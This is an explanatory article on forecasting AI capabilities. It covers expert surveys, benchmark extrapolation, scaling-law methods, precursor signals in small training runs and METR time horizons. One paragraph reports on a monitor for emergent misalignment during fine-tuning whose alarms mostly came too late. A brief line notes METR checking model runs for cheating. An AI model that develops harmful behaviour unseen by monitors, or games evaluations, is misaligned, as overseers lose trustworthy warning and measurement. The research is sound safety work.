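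FRI defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its headline date of 2050 is the median expert's forecast assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

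### When the question is part of the problem

The first survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. FRI originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error.

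The two figures can differ a good deal. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the share is then

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%.$$

Someone who was certain of rapid progress but expected almost no one on the panel to recognize it could give the same answer. Some respondents probably also misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress. FRI had a good reason for its wording, because a vote can be counted and scored even though nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid". However, nobody can tell from the answers how likely the experts themselves thought rapid progress was.

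Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Someone who expected less had to choose that scenario as the nearest match.

A question's detailed rules can also change the date on which a threshold counts as crossed. Steinhardt's MATH question did not allow calculators, because a program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer. Within weeks of the June 2023 deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code. If the question had asked when AI would pass 80% on MATH, the answer would have depended on whether that result counted.

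The people who set a scale sometimes change it while forecasts are running. AI Digest (2025) asked forecasters whether, during 2025, OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that defined these ratings. AI Digest then expected to declare the question unresolvable, but at the end of the year it resolved as "yes". The median forecast had been 30%, which gives a Brier score of 0.49 for a "yes" and no score if the question is voided.

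In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI has probably matched them on the institute's own benchmark. On Metaculus's questions, however, professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI systems in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*.

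Cowen's date looks much better than Silver's on FRI's benchmark, but on Metaculus's questions the crossing hasn't happened yet. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters and has a stake in the answer, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that an FRI blog post had left out the caveats superforecasters gave when they predicted this crossing.

### The survey that got the benchmarks about right

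The survey for 2025 is evidence against moving every AI forecast towards faster progress, a simple correction that might seem to follow from the XPT. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
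|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
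| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low. Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of the 684 intervals for the five benchmarks contained it, but there were only five results, so the close match is partly luck. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

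The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect by chance, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it solved about a quarter of the problems, up from 2%. Roughly a third of the respondents had answered before the announcement, and their median forecast was about 30 points too low, while the median among those who answered afterward was about 10 points too high.

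The respondents were not typical experts either. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also forecast only about a year ahead, whereas the XPT's AI questions ran for two or three years. Their results show that a group that expects fast progress can be about right on benchmarks and still greatly underestimate revenue, but they don't show that the XPT's superforecasters had corrected themselves.

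Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors model, took part and came third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, overestimating scores on all of them except FrontierMath. She also judged that her revenue prediction of about $17 billion had been much too pessimistic. Her errors were the reverse of the common view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

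Cotra misread a question about revenue, but the misreading didn't affect her forecast. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, and she thought it asked for the year's total. Her number matched the actual total of about $17 billion, and she first blamed the forecast's error on the misreading. She then remembered that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was already annualised, by the growth she expected, so the match was a coincidence.

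Staff of the AI Futures Project also entered. The group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place out of 413, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo in 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who, like him, answered before o3. Relative to other forecasters, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. Each had predicted too much progress on his worst benchmark. All three did well on Cybench, where most people had predicted too little progress.

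All three placed well, so people with short timelines can be good at forecasting a year ahead. The results don't test the AI 2027 scenario's most important claim, that progress will speed up once AI does the research.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters often explain their numbers in writing, and analysts have read these explanations to find out why forecasts failed. The evidence is limited because only a few dozen of AI Digest's respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI already knew the results when it read the explanations. A bad argument in a failed forecast is a convincing cause of the failure only if the same argument was less common in successful forecasts.

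The best-supported explanation for these errors is that forecasters started from out-of-date results. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the record on the MATH benchmark in 2024 would be below 55%. They had not taken into account that Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt suspects that the AI experts did better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

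About half of the error on the revenue question came from the starting figure, and half from the growth forecast. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth from $6.4 billion was about 4.8-fold. The starting figure and the growth forecast were each too low by a factor of about 1.4, which together explains why the result was nearly twice the forecast.

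Similarly, AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points, and the actual score was 82%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error, but it is only a guess that respondents would have predicted the same gain from a higher starting score.

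Some respondents' explanations of their Cybench forecasts contained a different mistake. They said the benchmark was hard, and they did not extrapolate from past scores. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might be useful to attackers and attract scrutiny. This expectation about what companies would publish lowered their forecasts of what the models could do.

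Forecasters may also have expected too little investment. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 34% to 91.4%. At 11% a year, spending rises 1.7-fold in five years, and at 34% it rises 4.3-fold. Because spending is the main input, a forecaster who expects it to grow so slowly will also expect slow progress.

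Low spending forecasts cannot explain why the superforecasters did worse than the experts. The experts' range for spending, 5.7% to 19.5%, was almost as low as the superforecasters', yet the experts gave the AI results two to four times the probability. (The experts who answered the spending questions included some from fields other than AI.) Some of the experts' advantage must have come from something else, perhaps from following new results more closely.

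Steinhardt also reviewed the reasoning behind his forecast. In July 2022 he had listed several ways MATH scores could improve over the next year and guessed that together they might add about 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened, though he had expected only some of them to. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data. He had also forgotten that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects, as happened in 2023, when the model that set the record had much less extra training on mathematics than Minerva. His forecast was good partly because these mistakes offset each other.

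Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. After o3, respondents overestimated FrontierMath scores. An Epoch AI researcher had expected the score to go well above 50% and later thought he had given o3 too much weight. The starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. A few respondents also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum given in the survey.

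Forecasters outside the AI companies also lack information that insiders have. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. When a company keeps a result private for that long, outsiders can be forecasting when it will announce a milestone that has already been reached.

### Whom to believe about the long run

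The XPT's organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whose long-term forecasts deserve more weight. Experts and superforecasters disagreed considerably about the long term. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert's chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% and the median superforecaster's as 1%. For any catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%.

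The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gave no reason to favour either side's view of those risks.

The test was not very sensitive, however. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, and luck hides real correlations. Suppose that only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflected skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would then show up as about

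$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.16,$$

and with 169 people anything below about 0.15 is hard to tell from zero. So the XPT rules out a strong link between accuracy and beliefs but not a modest one.

In other settings, accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, according to a growing body of research cited in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu), which used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. But those forecasters were answering similar questions over similar periods. Forecasters have no comparable record on questions such as human extinction by 2100, and skill at noticing recent benchmark results may be of little use in answering them.

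The AI Digest survey has a similar gap between short-run and long-run forecasts. The AI Futures Project pointed out that respondents had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which it wrote would, taken naively, indicate that AI is roughly on track for 2030. The benchmark results support later dates just as well, because the same post reports that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI put the later group very slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be chance.

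The two groups can agree on benchmark forecasts and still disagree about what high scores mean. Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI explains that someone can hold that view without expecting slow progress on tests, if he thinks that high scores bring AI only a little closer to doing real jobs. Correct benchmark forecasts cannot settle this disagreement, but evidence about what AI does in real work could. Both groups underestimated revenue, the survey's most practical measure.

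Another way to settle such disagreements is to look for early events that would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

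The next large batch of XPT questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would count substantially in their favour. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, and their Brier score on the question will be better by 0.008.

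## Training experiments that test whether a precursor predicts a new ability

Researchers who train small models can repeat a run dozens of times and record when an ability appears, whereas AI systems' first gold at the Olympiad happened only once. Researchers can also build models that will never acquire the ability, which supplies the negative cases that historical records lack.

### Abilities that small models gave no sign of

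Much of this work responds to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and large ones scored far better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that no one could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

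The scale at which an ability appeared differed between model families. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about $10^{23}$. A forecaster who applied GPT-3's figure to LaMDA would have expected the ability at a fifth of the compute it took.

Researchers can also mistake an ability that appears only at larger scale for an impossible one. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers named the architecture and the training objective as possible causes and suggested a different design. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, beat chance using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

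### Whether the jump is in the model or in the score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparent jumps in ability to how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, the score can stay near zero and then rise sharply while accuracy on single digits improves steadily. Success on a twenty-step task can jump in the same way. With measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer also produced a jump in an image model's score by applying all-or-nothing scoring. The institute's article discussed this under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

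Wei and colleagues examined the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that came next. On six tasks, the loss was improving while the scores were still close to chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. A forecaster can use a smooth measure to predict when a model will pass a test only if they know which value of the measure corresponds to passing.

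A smooth measure can also improve for the wrong reason, as Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on Brier's original scale, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, although neither model's answers depend on the question.

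Some jumps in performance still appear when researchers change the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, among other tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped together during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

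A forecaster needs something she can measure in small models and a reliable way to convert it into the score she cares about, whether or not this dispute is settled.

### The forecasts OpenAI made for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before it had the results. One was of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted the formula

$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

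where $C$ is training compute, to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

The other forecast was of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a group of problems $P$, OpenAI used

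$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

Suppose the left side is 4 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) is then 1.8% for the small model and 14%, 37% and 61% after one, two and three tenfold increases. The pass rate rises steeply even though the formula is smooth, and someone who has estimated $\alpha$ and $k$ from weak models can predict the rise.

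OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that its forecasts for four of the other five were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This forecast was made in advance and spans a thousandfold gap in compute, which is rare. But the method only works if every model in the fit solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore predicts how fast models will improve at tasks they can already do occasionally. The 15 problems that OpenAI left out are the ones most like a capability threshold being crossed for the first time.

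OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance was still hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders cannot repeat any of these forecasts because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Many later researchers first predict a larger model's loss from its compute, and then predict its test score from that loss. The loss predictions are usually accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to 221 training runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the loss of 24 larger models. The average error is 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a more flexible formula.

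Going from loss to score is harder. In the best case, the relationship is

$$y = a \cdot \exp(c \cdot x) + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is the loss on text held out from training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. (Lourie and colleagues, who give this formula, call $x$ the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, but a caption in the same paper speaks of exponentiating the loss itself.)

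On a four-option test, guessing gives $b = 0.25$. With $a = 200$ and $c = -3$, a model with a loss of 3.0 scores 27%, one with a loss of 2.5 scores 36%, and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 75%. With $a = 10$ and $c = -2$, the score at a loss of 3.0 is also 27%, but at 2.0 it is only 43%. A forecaster who has tested only weak models, with losses near 3.0, cannot tell which curve applies. This is a bigger problem than error in the loss forecast, because even on the first curve, a 1% error in predicting the loss of 2.0 changes the score by only about 3 points.

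Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores closely followed this kind of curve on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did so when they measured it on computer code.

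Small changes in the set-up can also affect the results. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one project but improved steadily in another. The two projects differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one project's results seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% refers to the shape of the curves, not the share of forecasts that would have come true. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped jump as irregular, though someone who knew the shape in advance might have forecast it. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. Training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and is now routine, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might make scaling laws reliable too.

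*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts scores with a small neural network, trained on the score histories of public models, instead of a fixed formula. Its average error on 66 tasks is 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-curve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtests forecasts of pass rates and finds them useful when the models used to fit them have at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When all of those models have less, the errors grow and the fitted parameters become unreliable.

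### Fine-tuning as a probe

When every available model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no curve to fit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by giving weak models extra training on the task itself (fine-tuning). The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowered that scale further.

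Snell and colleagues describe a model's score as flat until its loss $L$ falls to some point $E$, and as rising in a straight line after that:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B.$$

The point $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Researchers fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, and then set the amount of data, $D$, to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $E$ is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

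To test this, the researchers fitted the formulas to training snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They predicted $E$ to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms) on all four tasks. They then removed the strongest snapshots to see how early the method would still have worked.

| Task | Compute at the crossing, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
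|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If developers' largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a factor of 4.3 would give about a year's warning and a factor of 1.9 less than six months. The GSM8K figure slightly overstates the warning, because it uses the earliest successful forecast, and a later forecast from stronger models narrowly failed.

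Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Based on the performance of fine-tuned versions, the team predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The team could not check this prediction, and a larger model trained on different data would not test it.

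The APPS forecast also shows that the earlier tests defined success loosely. They counted an error of 0.1 nats as a success, but the predicted crossing is only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. At that scale, a 0.1-nat error would put the predicted model size off by a factor of two or three.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the crossing. It might speed up a change that larger models go through anyway, or it might bring out an ability that the weak model already has. In the second case, anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the ability well before the predicted date.

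### Hints and expert solutions

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave weak models part of the answer instead of retraining them. In one version the model sees the beginning of a worked solution, in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden, and in a third a stronger model influences its choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored near zero without help.

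Extra help had much the same effect as extra scale, so the team fitted both together. Leaving out the terms for floors and ceilings, their formula is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, $C$ is the logarithm of compute and $H$ is the amount of help. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute is worth another 20% of the solution. A small model that scores 26% when it sees 60% of the solution should then need three tenfold increases to score 26% unaided.

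In their best test, they fitted the formula to models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, which scored about 2% or less on GSM8K. A model with a thousand times as much compute scored 25.9%. The formula predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. When fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary method predicted a score near 100% for a larger one that scored 12%.

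The team ran these backtests with access to the results and chose its formula after looking at how all the models behaved. The accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. The average error in the GSM8K test was 3.3 points with several runs at most model sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original runs.

The main results exclude the pairs of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero, on the grounds that prediction there is trivial. An appendix covers them. These negative cases are valuable to forecasters because a method that predicts success from hinted scores might raise false alarms on them.

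A method that needs less compute is to run the model on an expert's solution and record how highly it ranks each token the expert wrote. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built 80 measures of this kind in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's crucial step when given the preceding steps.

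Patel and colleagues used 80 measures, taken from early snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at the end of training, about 18 times further on. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for those from compute. But the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exact. No single measure worked best on every test, so a forecaster has to choose one before knowing which will predict accurately.

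### Thirty runs and a copying ability

All these methods predict a score at a given scale or point in training. Howe instead predicted when an ability called induction would appear within a single training run. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model with this ability predicts "B". Induction relies on a component called an induction head. This head needs a simpler precursor, the previous-token head, which passes information about each token to the position after it.

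He trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point. An alarm went off when a measure of the previous-token head reached 0.10. He counted the threshold as crossed when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two checks in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means giving the right token about seven times the probability.

The crossings came between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarms preceded them by a median of 975 steps, about 15% of the run, and came in almost the same order as the crossings (rank correlation 0.977).

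Howe then compared this with an alarm based on training loss, choosing the alarm's level with hindsight to give it the best chance. The rank correlation was again 0.977, but the median lead time was only 50 steps. The loss alarm ranked the runs correctly because it went off just as the ability was emerging. Howe had registered rank correlation as his only measure for this comparison. After the tie, he concluded that forecasts must always be scored on lead time as well.

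The 975 steps should be judged against the spread of the crossings, all 30 of which fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Someone who knew the set-up could have guessed "around step 6,500" before training began and been wrong by at most 900 steps. The precursor improved on this by narrowing the forecast to a window of 300 steps, but Howe's setting was already fairly predictable.

He then set his rule before applying it to new settings. The first row of the table shows an ordinary check on runs he had kept out of the calibration, and the other three show blind tests.

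| Setting | Predicted window for the crossing | Crossings inside the window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, new runs | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Larger model, less repetition in the text | the same | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | the same | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step number | 5 of 5 | none |

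Howe replaced the fixed window because it failed when the learning rate changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and crossing 2.27 times as long, so a forecast from the fixed window would have been about 1,100 steps too early. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the crossing, typically 84%, and he used that fraction for the last test.

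The new rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, its window is almost 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the original, so correctly predicting all five crossings is a weaker result than it seems. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84%.

### A language built to mislead

One precursor, the previous-token head, gave ten false alarms in ten runs after Howe changed the training language. In the new language, the previous token helps predict the next one directly, so the head formed even in models that could not learn induction. The false alarms came between steps 650 and 4,400.

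He solved this by requiring both the previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying to be present at the same check. Neither signal was enough alone, since the copying signal briefly gave false alarms in two of the ten runs where induction developed. The combined rule, which he had set beforehand, gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that acquired induction, it gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning and ranked the crossings in the correct order.

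Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", which is too strong. If the true rate were 25%, ten blocked runs would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time. Even if all 33 blocked runs in his language-model experiments are counted as one sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Someone else might also think of a language for which both signals are wrong at once.

Howe experimented with a different effect, grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. A forecaster that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but failed when Howe changed how the models were trained. The change disturbed the features that had kept false alarms down.

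Nobody appears to have replicated the forecasting results independently. Howe did check the precursor in three families of models trained by other groups, and in each family it appeared before the ability. But those groups released only one run for each configuration, and all five Pythia models he examined acquired induction at the same point in training, so he could not use them to test whether the precursor predicts differences in timing. His preregistrations are in his own public repository, not with a third party.

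The closest comparison from other researchers, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), is less encouraging. It tests a monitor for harmful behaviour that develops during fine-tuning. In the 24 runs with both an alarm and a crossing, the alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the crossing in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead time was zero. Like Howe's loss rule, the monitor had few false positives but gave its alarm too late to be a forecast. It tracked misbehaviour rather than a new skill, so the result is only indirect evidence about capabilities.

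### What separates these experiments from frontier models

Howe trained his models on a single consumer graphics card and was able to run the same configuration 30 times. A company usually trains its largest model only once. It can measure a precursor during that run, but it has no identical runs from which to learn how long after the precursor the ability appears.

Induction is also unusually well understood, and researchers knew which component it depended on before Howe began. Nobody has identified the internal parts behind most of the abilities that worry safety researchers, so there is no known component to monitor for early warning. Hints and fine-tuning avoid this problem because they need only worked solutions or training examples, but those may be hard to get for tasks that no one has done yet.

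Negative cases are also scarce, so Howe suggests that companies build a library of small models that cannot acquire a given ability, either by removing the training data it needs or by choosing an architecture that rules it out. This is easy when the ability is copying in an artificial language, but removing everything that contributes to a broad skill such as finding software vulnerabilities would be much harder and might damage the model's other abilities.

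All the fits also assume that the large model will be trained the same way as the small ones, but companies keep changing how they train. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that, among released models, limits fitted to earlier generations held for later ones on four of six tasks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

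Long practical tasks are also expensive to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack used by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At those prices, seeing one success from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would cost $3 million to $5 million on average. They propose replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, which would make successes common enough to measure, but they have not tried this.

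The forecasts are in units of compute, model size or training steps, so forecasters still have to convert them into dates. Snell and colleagues' APPS forecast puts the crossing at about 325 billion parameters. Even if that is exactly right, the date depends on when, or whether, Meta trains a model of that size on the same data.

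## Extrapolating from the test scores of released AI models

An analyst with a few years of test scores can plot them against the models' release dates, fit a line and estimate when it will cross the threshold. But few tests stay useful that long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models get close to full marks and their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no long run of scores to fit a trend line to.

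Scores on even very hard tests can rise quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, launched in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle environments that people can solve completely, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. A straight line through the first two scores would have given about 40% for September.

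METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale meant to outlast any single test.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit, measures an AI model's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with METR's chart of the results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It runs each AI model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time a task takes, the curve is

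$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $k$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h/4^{1/k}$.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, discusses the first figure as "4 hours and 50 minutes". The two horizons imply that $k$ was about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplied the model's odds of success by 1.5. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not report horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

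A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself works. Its chances can differ from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

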